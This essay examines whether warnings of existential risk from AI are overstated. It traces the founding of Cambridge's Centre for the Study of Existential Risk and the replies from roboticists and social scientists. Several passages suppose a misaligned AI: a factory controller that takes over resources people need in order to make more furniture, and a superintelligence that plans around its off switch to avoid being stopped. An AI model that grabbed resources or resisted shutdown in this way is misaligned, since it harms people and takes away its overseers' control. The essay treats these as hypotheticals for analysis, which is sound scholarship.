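# Are warnings of existential risk from AI overstated? The Cambridge Centre and its critics in robotics and social science

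## The Cambridge Centre and its warning about AI, 2012

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, below "the Centre") at the University of Cambridge studies dangers that could wipe out humanity or bring down civilisation, and looks for ways to reduce them. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the software engineer Jaan Tallinn founded it in 2012 and named artificial intelligence (AI) as one of these dangers. This led to a dispute that continues today. Roboticists replied that the machines the founders had in mind were far off or physically implausible. Social scientists replied that such fears come more from people than from machines, and that they draw attention from harms already happening.

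Today the Centre is one of three research centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which the university launched in 2023. Its researchers work on biological, environmental and AI risks, and on how to manage extreme technological risk in general, according to CSER's *About us* page.

### From a taxi to a research centre

Tallinn, one of the engineers behind the video-call program Skype, became interested in the subject in 2007 through an online essay called "Staring into the Singularity", according to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* In August 2011 he told a conference in Copenhagen that he had no doubt people would create an AI in the near future, and that he worried AIs superior to humans would wipe out humanity. He wanted more people to think about that risk. One listener wrote about the talk the next day in Backreaction's *Will AI cause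 the extinction of humans?* (2011), wishing they had something intelligent to tell him but admitting they knew little about the topic.

Price shared a taxi with Tallinn at that conference. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, an essay for the New York Times, Price (2013) recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Price had heard the idea before, but never from someone with such a career in software. He was about to take up a new chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Rees, a former president of the Royal Society who had long warned that humanity might destroy itself with its own technology. Price brought Tallinn and Rees together.

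Hebden (2015) reports in *Playing with Technological Dominoes* that the Centre's website went up in June 2012 and that, under Rees's influence, its list of topics soon included synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering. Price told Hebden that the founders had deliberately filled the advisory board with eminent people, including Stephen Hawking, to counter any impression of "flakiness". At an anniversary panel (CSER, 2021), Tallinn recalled three visions among the founders for the Centre, which were to be close to the British government, to make the topic better known, and to do deep academic research. The research came last, as the first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015. The 2012 warning was therefore the opinion of three founders, with no work by the Centre yet to support it.

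An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse or loss of control from which humanity could never recover. A laboratory-made plague that left no survivors would be an example. A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity could recover. At a seminar the Centre held in 2015, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch warned that an altered bird flu virus could kill more than a billion people if it escaped from a laboratory. That would be an unprecedented catastrophe, but billions of people would remain to rebuild. Usage varies, and Price used "existential risk" more narrowly than most, to mean catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they come from human technology. He left out asteroids and volcanoes because he thought scientists had studied them better and they were probably the smaller threat.

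### The founders' argument

Price and Tallinn argued against complacency in August 2012 in *Artificial intelligence*, an article for The Conversation, and Price repeated the argument in his essay the following January. They argued that human-level intelligence must be physically possible, since it already exists in nature in a space the size of a skull. Sceptics often cited the field's long record of hype and disappointment, and Price and Tallinn replied that people had once said the same of heavier-than-air flight, even though birds could fly.

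They then described human ability as a level line and machine ability as a rising one that should sooner or later cross it. Their evidence for the rise was that the computing power on a chip was doubling every two years, and that programs had already beaten people at chess and trivia games and were overtaking them at other skills one by one. This is the least rigorous part of the case, because computing power is not a measure of intelligence, and a collection of separate skills need not add up to a general one. Price and Tallinn conceded that nobody knew how large the gap was. The only date they could offer came from a study by the Oxford philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which suggested that engineers might be able to copy a working brain in software around the middle of the century.

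Price compared human intelligence to Mount Fuji to explain why machines might surpass it. People have lived on this peak for hundreds of generations and dominate the surrounding country from it, but its height is an accident of biology. A brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on few calories a day, and evolution had to build it from what was already there. Engineers work under other constraints, so they may be able to build higher peaks, or peaks of quite different shapes. People owe their position on the planet to their superior intelligence alone, so Price thought losing that advantage would end business as usual, whatever came next.

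The idea that AI could go from matching human ability to far exceeding it comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codes. In 1965 Good described an intelligence explosion, a feedback process in which AI improves AI, so that ability rises very fast. If a program wrote software slightly better than its makers did, they could set it to work on its own code. The improved version would find further improvements, and progress would then move at the speed of the machine. The result would be a superintelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every kind of thinking. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) also includes emotional and practical ability in its definition. Good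 believed that the "survival of man" depended on building such a machine, as the University of Cambridge recalled when it announced the Centre. The Centre's founders accepted his mechanism but warned that such a machine could threaten human survival. The mechanism assumes that programming limits progress. If chips or slow experiments are the limit, better programmers will speed things up by less.

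The founders feared that a machine would harm people through indifference, not hatred. It would regard them as a driver regards the insects on the windscreen. Hostility, they wrote, is an animal emotion. So are love and the wish to survive. People have these because of their evolutionary history, and a program would have no reason to share them. In Price's example, the machine controlling a furniture factory has one simple goal, to make more furniture, and works out that it could raise output enormously by taking over resources that people need to live. It pursues furniture far beyond what the factory's owners would reasonably want. AI researchers now use the word misalignment for such a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want.

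In the university's announcement, Price compared the risk from AI to what is happening to gorillas, which are dying out mainly because humans run their environment to suit themselves, and hardly at all because of human ill will. He told the Associated Press that the threat would come once computers directed resources to their own goals at the expense of things people need, such as a sustainable environment, as Hui (2012) reported in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*. The founders were encouraged that humans, unlike gorillas, are designing the thing that may threaten them. Hundreds of developers are still building AI and could choose to make it safer.

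Price answered three objections in his essay. The first was that nobody can say what intelligence is. He replied that we should look at what it does. It lets humans control their surroundings better than other animals do, he argued, and a machine might do that better still. The second was that minds have something computers will always lack. Price allowed that this might be true but argued that it would not make machines safe, just as a furniture factory is not safe merely because it cannot write philosophy. The third was that AI had failed too often. Price challenged sceptics to say what level machines could reach, such as that of a fish or an early mammal, and then to name the next thing biology does that no machine could do.

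The challenge is a good one, but it mostly shifts the burden of proof. If no sceptic can meet it, human-level machines are possible in principle, but we learn little about when anyone will build one. Price granted that building one might be too hard for the foreseeable future. His argument also relied heavily on control of the environment, the subject on which roboticists had most to say, because they know how hard it is to make a machine act in the physical world.

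The founders thought the possibility of a disaster was enough to justify work on AI risk. Police send expensive robots to inspect suspicious packages, although very few of the packages are bombs. Tallinn compared work on AI risk to wearing a seat belt, and Rees, in an interview with WNYC Studios, compared it to house insurance. Price later stated the idea as the low-bar principle, that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it needs to be to deserve attention. Such reasoning can seem to justify worrying about anything. *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a post on a University of Oxford blog, gives the example of demon-summoning, which would also be very bad if it worked, but which hardly anyone would spend money on. A danger must first meet some minimum standard of plausibility. The post argues that AI meets it, since experts disagree about the risk and a modest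 amount of research could narrow the disagreement.

The founders' conclusions were fairly mild. Price saw "cause for concern" and thought it sensible to look for ways to improve the odds. He had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn had been in the taxi, and Tallinn was not always so gloomy. Price gave reporters a date of "this or the next century", so a critic who says such machines are a hundred years away does not contradict him.

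### The press and the Terminator

The university announced the project on Sunday 25 November 2012. It listed biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change as risks alongside AI, but within two days press coverage focused on robots. The BBC illustrated its article, *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied*, with a picture from *The Terminator*, a film in which a military computer system called Skynet turns on its makers. The Sun reported that Cambridge was to open a centre for "Terminator studies", and Fox News carried the story as *'Terminator center' to open at Cambridge University*. In the New Statesman, Brooks (2012) joked that the project came rather late, since the Mayan apocalypse was due that December, and introduced Rees as a "noted doom-monger".

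A reader of the forum thread *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012) checked the 16 news stories linked there. Eight had a picture from the Terminator films, and eleven mentioned the films in the text. Only one story, *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* in New Scientist (Coghlan, 2012), had no Terminator pictures and no reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It listed escaped robots alongside nuclear war, designer plagues and climate change.

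The journalists had some excuse for emphasizing AI, because the university's own announcement opened with Good's ultra-intelligent machine, mentioned his work as an adviser on *2001*, and gave far more room to AI than to any other danger. A commenter in the same thread, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was in touch with the founders, described the publicity as a deliberate "media splash". But the newspapers added the killer robots themselves, and this misrepresented the argument. Skynet is humanity's enemy, while Price had spoken of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". The BBC printed those words under its Terminator picture.

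Rees told WNYC Studios that the risks that appeal most to journalists may be the least probable, and that he wanted academics to work out which ones deserved attention. When asked which risk he considered least probable, he named the runaway computer, and said he hoped its probability was zero but did not know. His later answers were even more cautious.

In her net.wars column *Robot wars* (2012), Wendy Grossman was glad that someone was thinking about such risks but found synthetic biology a more immediate danger. She thought the real threat from killer machines did not require superhuman intelligence. Human Rights Watch had just called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, arguing that they could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Grossman added that partly automated weapons were already dangerous, because an operator with seconds to decide will tend to accept whatever the machine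 proposes. This is an example of a near-term harm, one that AI and robots cause now or could cause with existing technology, as are biased decisions, surveillance and job loss.

### Four meanings of "overstated"

People who call the warning overstated can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may leave the rest untouched.

Critics who call the warning overstated may mean that the probability is lower than it implies. A commenter under Slashdot's *Cambridge University To Open "Terminator Center" To Study Threat From AI* made this argument early, calling AI perhaps the least likely of the listed threats to kill everyone, "seeing as it doesn't exist". The relevant evidence includes forecasts that have come due, measurements of what machines can do, and tests of whether they pursue ends their makers did not want. In 2012 there was little to test. The founders had published no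 estimate, and Price declined to endorse Tallinn's remark in the taxi, which taken literally put the danger very high. Expert opinion was too divided to help much. Hebden reported that some leading developers expected human-level AI within 30 to 40 years, while others thought it might take 300.

A critic may instead argue that the founders misunderstood the danger, either because intelligence may not be able to grow without a body or because the harm may come through slow damage to institutions rather than a sudden loss of control. Someone who believes this can still think AI is very dangerous. The relevant evidence is how engineers build AI systems and how those systems fail. Historians and anthropologists can explain where images of rebellious machines come from, but a fear that owes something to films may still be well founded. Press coverage confused this criticism from the start, because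 the Terminator scenario is easy to refute, and refuting it does not answer the furniture factory example.

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources from near-term harms. This claim does not depend on how likely extinction is, since even a sound warning could crowd out work on autonomous weapons. Testing it would require tracking news coverage, research funding and legislation over time, or running experiments that compare how much present harms worry people who have and have not read about extinction. Grossman's column shows that reporters preferred robots to weapons policy that week, but not that weapons policy suffered as a result. The newspaper Eesti Elu noted that the Centre's material on AI raises privacy, bias and inequality as well as extinction.

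Finally, a critic may ask whom the warnings serve. According to CSER, Lalitha Sundaram, one of the Centre's early researchers, worried that outsiders would dismiss it as a vanity project. Later critics asked whether the warnings served companies and wealthy donors. Records of funding, shareholdings and lobbying can help answer that question, as can comparing the policies people ask for with those that would profit them. This evidence cannot establish whether a warning is true, and it can be mixed. Tallinn, for example, has spent his own money on keeping AI under control, but he was also an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies now building the most capable systems.

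## An anthropologist and an engineer answer the Centre, 2013 to 2015

Eight months after the Centre's announcement, Cambridge's Department of Engineering put five questions about robots to three researchers: Martin Rees, the Centre's co-founder; Kathleen Richardson, an anthropologist who studies the people who build robots; and Daniel Wolpert, a professor of engineering who studies how the brain controls movement. The interview came out on 19 July 2013, according to the University of Cambridge's *We ask the experts* (2013). The science news site Phys.org reprinted it on 30 July as *Will robots take over the world?* (2013), and a Cambridge newspaper covered it in August as if it had just happened.

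None of the five questions mentioned the Centre or its founders' argument. Richardson and Wolpert were responding to the general idea of a machine takeover, and some of their answers apply better to the robots in headlines than to Price's furniture factory.

### Rees and the headlines

Metro's *Will robots wipe out mankind like Terminators?* (2012) had said that a team at Cambridge was "preparing for the worst". Rees sounded much calmer in Cambridge University Department of Engineering's *We ask the experts*. He expected robots to work in places people cannot reach, such as mines after an accident, and to help elderly and disabled people tie their shoelaces. He called progress towards machine intelligence "patchy". Computers could win at chess, but no robot could recognise and move the pieces on a real board as cleverly as a child. He thought robots might deal with their surroundings and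 with people as well as humans do later in the century. He wondered what people would then owe the robots, and whether to worry if the robots were bored.

When the department asked whether advances in AI should scare people, Rees said the ones who should worry were the "futurologists" who believe in the singularity, by which he meant a robot takeover driven by something like Good's intelligence explosion. He did not expect this by the middle of the century, but he did expect robots with superhuman intellect within a few centuries. He also worried that the computer networks people depend on might come to behave like a single brain, with goals contrary to human welfare. He advised keeping robots as "idiot savants" that calculate far better than people but cannot outwit them. He did not explain how to enforce that limit, which would be hard if the abilities that make a machine useful in business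 or war would also let it outwit its owners.

Two years later, Rees (2015) opened *How soon will robots take over the world?* by calling scientists "rotten forecasters", often worse than science fiction writers. The Centre's website introduced that article with a warning that AI had sent humanity "hurtling towards a post-human future". In a later speech, excerpted in Highfield's *Robots in 2050 and Beyond*, Rees asked only that people keep their minds open, "or at least ajar", to innovations that now seem like science fiction. Critics who attacked the prediction of an imminent uprising were therefore attacking a claim Rees had not made. But given his caution, nobody can cite him as an authority for a high probability of disaster either.

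### Wolpert on hands and creativity

Wolpert compared the robotics of 2013 with the computing of the 1960s, when expensive machines did simple, repetitive work. No robot had the dexterity of a five-year-old child. He expected this to change, and thought robots would become as common as smartphones, from microscopic ones for healthcare to human-sized ones that do household tasks or keep people company.

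Wolpert thought machines were already far better than people at navigating, remembering and searching, but less reliable and flexible at identifying objects or speech. He regarded those skills as precursors to "real intelligence", such as creative reasoning. He thought it "highly ambitious" to expect a machine close to human creative intelligence within 50 years, by 2063, though software has since advanced much faster than that.

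His forecast assumes that a machine must learn to see and hear well before it can reason creatively. Children develop roughly in that order, but computers had beaten grandmasters at chess before robots could handle the pieces. If machines can acquire skills in a different order from people, a robot's clumsy hands are poor evidence about what a program without hands will do. A robot's clumsiness still matters to the founders' argument, because a machine that took over the resources people live on would have to act on the physical world through robots, existing machinery or people who follow its instructions.

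Wolpert's answer about danger was mixed. He pointed out that computer viruses are simple programs that copy themselves and have already done damage, but that the real intelligence behind them is "the malicious designer". He thought the benefits of computers outweigh that damage, and he expected the same of robots in the near future. But he thought it reasonable to worry about a time when robots surpass human intelligence and can design robots more advanced than themselves. He thus accepted Good's mechanism as grounds for concern but doubted that it was close, a position not far from Price's own.

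Readers could easily miss that Wolpert's views were mixed. The department put the sentence expressing his concern at the top of its page, but without the part about robots designing better robots. The Cambridge newspaper story, Elliott's *Could Robots ever Take Over the World?*, opened with the film *I, Robot* and left out both Wolpert's concern and his 50-year forecast.

### Richardson on intelligence

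Richardson questioned the idea of an "objective" human intelligence and did not offer a date for when machines would overtake people. She said there are only cultural measures of intelligence, so the date depends on the measure people choose. Machines overtook people at arithmetic decades ago, but they might never do so at comforting a frightened child. In an interview for Everything Zoomer's *Could We Confuse Qualities of Humans and Machines?* (2016), she called predictions about AI exaggerated and traced them to a narrow, mathematical world view that does not value empathy. She added that no machine would ever replicate a human being. Isabel Millar, who writes on psychoanalysis and AI, also treats intelligence as a concept with a political and social history in Futures Podcast's *The Psychoanalysis of Artificial Intelligence w/ Isabel Millar*.

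This is a good objection to the founders' picture of machine ability as a line rising past human ability. Two lines can cross only if they are on the same scale, and if Richardson is right, there is no such scale, or there are many. But the danger does not depend on that picture. If a program can empty a bank's accounts, the bank loses its money whether or not the program counts as intelligent. Price had already made much the same reply. A lack of empathy is not reassuring either, because indifference was what the founders feared.

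Richardson also described a cycle in which each generation decides what is uniquely human, a machine meets the definition, and many people despair that humanity is about to be annihilated. The anthropologist Genevieve Bell, then at the chip company Intel, made a similar point in an interview with Tucker (2016, *Genevieve Bell*), saying that humanity's greatest fear is "about being irrelevant".

Richardson gave no examples of the cycle, although chess is an obvious candidate. If she is right, public alarm rises whenever a machine passes a symbolic test, even one unrelated to danger, so the amount of alarm is a poor guide to the risk. But losing a distinction, as the chess champion Garry Kasparov did when IBM's Deep Blue beat him, is different from losing one's life. The cycle also requires machines to keep meeting the definitions, which means their abilities are growing. Richardson correctly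 pointed out that no robots had yet risen up against humanity, but this is weak evidence about future machines, because no robot of 2013 could have done so even if it had been programmed to try.

### Fear of a copy

Richardson traced the fear of robots to the way people make them, which she called mimesis, meaning copying and representation. People who build a humanoid robot copy the human being, along with some of their own psychology and the ideas of their time. Others then personify the machine, just as they see faces in clouds, and take it for an independent threat. She compared this to animism, the personification of nature, and returned to the idea in the essay *Technological Animism*. She concluded that the fear of robots has more to do with "human fear of each other" than with anything technical in the machines.

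Her fieldwork at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supports the part about copying. She studied how roboticists reproduce their own bodies in the humanoid robots they develop, as Roderick (2024) explains in *Autism Robot Therapy, Remediation, and Mimetic Disabling*. She also found that they constantly consulted stories about robots while building real ones. In *Reading Robots*, DeFalco likewise argues that real and fictional robots shape each other.

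The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner studied people's fear of robots. According to the Goethe-Institut's *Why are humans scared of robots?*, they showed people a robot called Kaspar in a human-looking form and a more machine-like one. People thought the human-looking one was more likely to have feelings, and it unnerved them more. A person described as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear disturbed them in a similar way.

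These findings help explain why androids make people uneasy, but they do not measure how dangerous any machine is. People may have inherited a fear of snakes, for example, and some snakes are still venomous. Such an explanation can show that people would feel a fear with or without a danger, in which case the fear alone is no evidence of one. But the founders based their argument on goals and resources, not on this fear, and their example was a factory controller with no face or body for anyone to find uncanny.

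They had also warned against personifying machines, but did not always avoid it themselves. Price spoke of a machine's "interests", and Rees, in the same interview as Richardson, of a network with "a mind of its own". The argument does not depend on such language, since a program that simply picks whichever plan yields the most furniture could do the same damage.

Fear of other people can be justified too. Wolpert's virus writer uses a machine to do harm, and could do more harm with a more capable one. In that case, Richardson's explanation attributes the danger to the machine's owner instead of the machine, but doesn't show that the danger is any smaller.

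### Annihilation anxiety

Richardson developed these ideas in *An Anthropology of Robots and AI: Annihilation Anxiety and Machines* (2015), a book based on the fieldwork she began at MIT in May 2003. It starts from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot". The play's robots are manufactured workers, and it ends with the extinction of humanity. By the 2000s, the researchers at MIT were building "social" robots instead. They imagined these robots as children, made them unthreatening or even cute, and encouraged adults to treat them as a parent would.

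Richardson disagreed with the French sociologist Bruno Latour about where the anxiety comes from. As she presents his view, people fear machines because they place humans above everything else. She thought the fear came from treating humans and machines as equals, with no quality unique to humans. The roboticists and computer scientists she studied tended to see people as very complex machines. In her account, "the social", meaning the ties between people, is annihilated, and people must become simpler, more predictable and less independent for robots to fit into society.

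This catastrophe is different from the one the founders described, and it could happen without anyone dying. It supports the criticism that the warnings rest on a wrong idea of the danger, but both catastrophes are possible. Richardson's evidence comes from close observation in a few laboratories where people were building humanoid robots, so we can learn less from it about programmers whose software has no body.

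Her account of the cause also has a gap. If treating people and machines as equals produces the fear, the engineers who hold that view most firmly should be among the most frightened, yet many of them were happily building robots. Richardson said in the 2013 interview that some people welcome machine intelligence as a chance to create new life, and that understanding why reactions differ requires knowing which models of mimesis went into the robots. But she did not say there which models lead to fear and which to enthusiasm, and without that the theory is hard to test.

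### Can belief make machines powerful?

Richardson also claimed that when people locate the problem in machines, they imagine the machines to be more powerful than they really are, "and subsequently they become so".

Richardson's fieldwork offers some evidence that people overestimate robots. *Partial artefacts* describes how MIT roboticists filmed demonstrations for examiners, funding agencies and the public. The robots often malfunctioned, so the researchers repeated the demonstration until they had filmed a success, and in the meantime acted out the robot's part themselves. Outsiders saw the successful footage and took the robots for working, intelligent products. In *Why the Sex Robot Becomes the Killer Robot*, Atanasoski and Vora argue more broadly that machines look autonomous because the human labour behind them is hidden.

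None of this shows that the machines then became powerful. Richardson did not describe how that would happen, but it could plausibly happen in at least two ways. People who expect powerful machines may pay for their development, as Tallinn did when he invested in Anthropic. They may also defer to machines that do not deserve it, as the weapons operators do in Grossman's column.

Researchers could test the effect on deference by telling some operators that a system almost never errs and telling others its true error rate, then counting how often each group overrules a wrong recommendation. The effect on investment is harder to isolate, because impressive machines can be a cause of belief as well as a result of it. A historian would need to find out whether the money arrived before the machines' abilities did. Warnings may also prompt precautions, which would counteract these effects. Social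 scientists later studied the people who issue the warnings. The claim that warnings increase deference and investment is of limited use to anyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, because it implies that machines will become powerful.

### Robots as carers

Richardson's most practical objection concerned a near-term harm, the use of robots to look after elderly or infirm people. She was content for robots to explore outer space, where people cannot easily go, but she thought people were better at such tasks as care and asked "why would we prefer a machine do them for us?" Rees had just named help for elderly and disabled people as one of the two main uses of robots, and Wolpert expected robots to serve as companions.

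In 2015 she launched the Campaign Against Sex Robots, according to Aarhus University. In *Challenging Sociality*, Richardson (2018) criticised the idea that a robot could replace a friend or therapist, particularly for autistic children. She had taken a robot into a London school for her research and had advised on ethics for a European project on robot-assisted autism therapy. She objected to roboticists' comparisons between autistic people and machines, which she thought deprived people of their humanity.

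Much depends on what the robot replaces. A machine that ties shoelaces might let an old man dress without waiting for help, and leave his carer more time to talk to him. If the care home uses it to employ fewer carers, he may have less company than before. Comparing staffing and residents' loneliness in homes with and without such robots would help show which happens more often.

Others have used Richardson's style of explanation against worries like hers. The robot ethicist Kate Darling attributes the fear that robots will replace companions, carers and lovers partly to a human tendency to project life onto machines, according to a Times Higher Education review of her book *The New Breed*. Even if Darling is right about the psychology, robots could still replace carers. Likewise, the founders' warning could be correct even if people are inclined to believe it for bad reasons.

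## Roboticists against the superintelligence warnings, 2014 to 2018

The warnings reached a much larger audience in 2014. That spring the physicist Stephen Hawking, who sat on the Centre's advisory board, wrote a newspaper article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They repeated Good's argument that machines could keep improving their own design, and named more immediate dangers, including autonomous weapons and economic upheaval. They complained that hardly anyone outside a few non-profit institutes, such as the Cambridge Centre, was doing serious research on the problem.

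Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was blunter, tweeting in August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that developing it was like "summoning the demon". CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* reported his words to the Centre's readers, along with his suggestion that governments might need to oversee the technology. In December, when an interviewer asked about the software that helped him to speak, Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

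Several of the roboticists who objected were answering these short remarks, not the longer article. Someone who shows that machines cannot hate people has answered Musk's remark about a demon but not Price's example of the furniture factory.

### Winfield's chain of "ifs"

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at the University of the West of England in Bristol, had joined the argument in March. Newspapers had just reported a prediction by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor working at Google, that robots would outsmart people by 2029. Winfield disagreed in Robohub's *Why robots will not be smarter than humans by 2029* (2014). He argued that people have several kinds of intelligence, including the social kind that lets them guess what others believe. He also thought intelligence required embodiment, a body that senses and acts in the physical world. Engineers would have to design a robot's body and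 mind together, and nobody knew how. A robot with the potential of a human baby would also need years to grow up, so even one built immediately might miss the 2029 deadline.

Winfield compared computing power to the marble for a cathedral. A builder needs a lot of it, but it is no use without a design and the skill to carry it out. This is a good reply to Price and Tallinn, who had cited the doubling of chip power as evidence that machines were catching up. The reply is weaker if computing power can help find the design. In deep learning, the method behind most of the recent progress in AI, a program adjusts huge numbers of internal settings until its answers improve, and no engineer has to work out the solution by hand.

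In August Winfield turned from the date to the danger. Winfield (2014), in *Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein’s monster*, a column for the Guardian, told the "doomsayers" that they were wrong. He argued that their disaster needs a chain of "ifs", all of which must come true. The founders' argument fits this pattern, with about five conditions:

1. People build an AI with human-level ability.
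2. The AI becomes able to improve its own design.
3. The improvements continue until it is superintelligent.
4. It pursues something that harms people, such as ever more furniture.
5. People fail to stop it.

The chance of all five is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these is 0.1, the product is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each is 0.5, it is about 3%, and if each is 0.8, it is about 33%. So the length of the chain does not by itself make the danger negligible. The result depends on these probabilities, which nobody in 2014 had a good way to estimate. The low-bar principle, which Price (2023) applied to AI in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, addresses the further question of whether even 1 in 100,000 is low enough to ignore.

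The probability of each later step should assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is easy to forget. By the fifth step, the computer is superintelligent and may have planned for its off switch. Someone who puts the chance of failing to stop it at 0.1, because the computers we know have off switches, has overlooked this. If the first step has a probability of 0.1 and each of the four later steps has a probability of 0.5 given the earlier ones, the product is about 0.6%. That is 625 times as high as the 1 in 100,000 that results from giving all five steps a probability of 0.1.

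Uncertainty about the whole subject has a similar effect. Suppose you think it equally likely that the pessimists are right and every step has a probability of 0.8, or that the sceptics are right and every step has a probability of 0.1. Your overall risk is the average of 33% and almost nothing, or about 16%. Averaging the steps first, to 0.45 each, and then multiplying gives less than 2%, which is too low because it treats the steps as independent, when in this example they are all likely or all unlikely together.

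The chain also covers only one route to disaster. If a machine could do the damage without redesigning itself, the second and third conditions no longer apply, and at 0.5 per step the risk rises from 3% to 12.5%. Three independent routes with a 3% risk each would give a total of about 9%. But the founders' machine would also have to gain control of factories, money or weapons, and sceptics can add that as a sixth condition, which lowers the product.

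Winfield's second complaint was about what he called the fallacy of privileging the hypothesis, which means singling out one possibility for attention without evidence that it deserves more than its many rivals. Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, asked readers to imagine that someone invents faster-than-light travel within a century. If he described enough nightmares that might follow from its misuse, they would soon want to stop all research on it and forget about climate change. He thought worry about the singularity was similarly distracting people from climate change and bioterrorism.

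Winfield is right that a detailed story can make an event feel more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. His comparison with faster-than-light travel is unfair to the founders in one respect, because such travel conflicts with well-tested physics, while human-level intelligence already exists in humans. The comparison with climate change is better, because scientists had decades of measurements of a warming planet and nothing comparable for AI. But his example is no evidence that worry about AI took anything away from climate research. The short list of institutes in Hawking's article suggests that there was little money to divert in 2014, though the worry may have diverted public attention.

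### Brooks and the vacuum cleaner

Rodney Brooks had run MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and his companies had put robots into homes and factories. In November 2014 he told everyone to relax, writing in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He argued that a dangerous machine would need an intention to do harm, a direct understanding of the world, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and dexterous hands or other tools to outdo them physically. He thought each of these would require much harder inventions than any engineers had made so far.

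His best evidence was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by his former company iRobot. He thought it perhaps had more volition than any other robot in the world, because most others repeated a fixed task or had a human operator. A Roomba comes out on schedule, finds its way around furniture that someone has moved, and avoids falling down stairs. When its sensors pick up the sound of dirt in the suction system, it circles over the spot until the noise dies down. But it treats a person as just another obstacle, and it has no representation of the house, the people who live there, or the fact that they bring in the dirt.

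Baxter, a factory robot from his next company, Rethink Robotics, was more aware of people. A worker could train it to put parts in a box, and it would abandon the movement if it dropped a part on the way. If it bumped into someone, it stopped and backed off. But it could not connect the person in its path with the person who had trained it, because its software put the two in different categories.

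These examples illustrate symbol grounding, the problem of connecting a machine's internal symbols to the things they stand for. A database may contain the sentence "people dislike dirt", but the words are only strings of characters unless something links "people" to the obstacle on the carpet. Brooks said researchers had known of this problem for decades and made little progress. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent twenty years writing down millions of sentences of common sense, yet no AI system had even a simple understanding of the world. In his view, deep learning had not solved the problem either. A program could learn to find cats in videos without learning that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders.

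The Roomba also shows that embodiment is not enough for intelligence, since it has a body and senses but understands almost nothing. It is harder to say whether embodiment is necessary, and Brooks's machines could not test this because they all had bodies. Programs have since learned a great deal about cats, dogs and salamanders from text and pictures alone, which counts against the strongest form of the claim that embodiment is necessary. That learning does not give them the hands Brooks had in mind, but he also allowed for "other tools", and a program that can send emails and pay people may be able to get them to do physical work for it.

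Brooks argued more persuasively that computing power alone would not close the gap. People had built winged aircraft for over a century, but engineers had only recently got one to land on a branch, which some bird does every microsecond. Faster computers helped, but the engineers first had to work out the mathematics of a stalling wing. Brooks said he would not believe that anyone might simulate a human cortex within 50 years until he saw a simulation of a simple worm's brain that produced all the worm's behaviour.

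Brooks's forecast of "centuries" is harder to defend. He cited a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and forecasters tended to put the breakthrough 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. Brooks concluded that people just guess, and he also called the timescale "a completely open question". If so, his own forecast is a guess as well, and he had no grounds for calling the worry a waste of time. He has since put dates on his forecasts and scored them in public, most recently in 2026.

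### Competence without malice

Other critics agreed with Brooks that machines lack the intentions needed to be malicious. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden said in the British Academy's *Thinking intelligently about artificial intelligence* that robots would not take over, partly because they "don't want anything" and do what people design them to do. But she added that a machine might solve a problem in a way that didn't suit the people who set it.

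Mark Bishop, a professor of cognitive computing at Goldsmiths in London, went further. Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, argued that no computer will ever match the whole of the human mind, for three reasons:

- **Consciousness.** Suppose that running the right program made a robot conscious. One can match the changing states of a rock, over a limited time, to the steps of that program. The rock would then have to be conscious too, which Bishop thought absurd.
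- **Understanding.** In a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He gives perfect answers and understands none of them, and Bishop thought a computer was in the same position.
- **Insight.** The mathematician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their thinking must go beyond what a computer can do.

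Bishop acknowledged that philosophers dispute these arguments. He concluded from them that a person working with an AI would always be more powerful than the AI alone, and that a robot that could not form its own goals would have no reason to subjugate anyone unless an engineer had programmed it to.

The first conclusion does not follow from the consciousness argument, since a machine might outperform people without feeling anything. The argument from insight does concern performance, but it has proved a poor forecast of what computers can do in mathematics. The second conclusion matters more here, and Russell had an answer to it.

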